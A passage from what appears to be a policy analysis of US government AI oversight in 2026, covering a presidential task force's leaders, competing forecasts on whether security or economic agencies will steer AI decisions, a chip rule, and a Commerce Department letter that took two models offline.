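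The same task force is further evidence for this forecast. Its three leaders are Jay Clayton, a lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The Treasury Secretary and the Vice President also take part (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has no budget or legal authority of its own, so its members' influence comes mostly from their other jobs and from the President's favour.

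Wallsten's account of American policy casts some doubt on both forecasts. In the spring he saw "a collection of unrelated decisions" by different officials under different pressures, with nobody in a position to absorb anything. The chip rule suggests this had begun to change by November, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it together and a third body issued it.

Each forecast could come true for different decisions. Security agencies have the better claim to judge a model's hacking ability, which is all that the benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures. Economic departments have the better claim to decide on chips, investment and jobs, as they already do. But putting civilian departments in charge would not guarantee open government. The Commerce Department sent the letter that took Fable and Mythos offline, which was the most secretive intervention of 2026 that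 became public.
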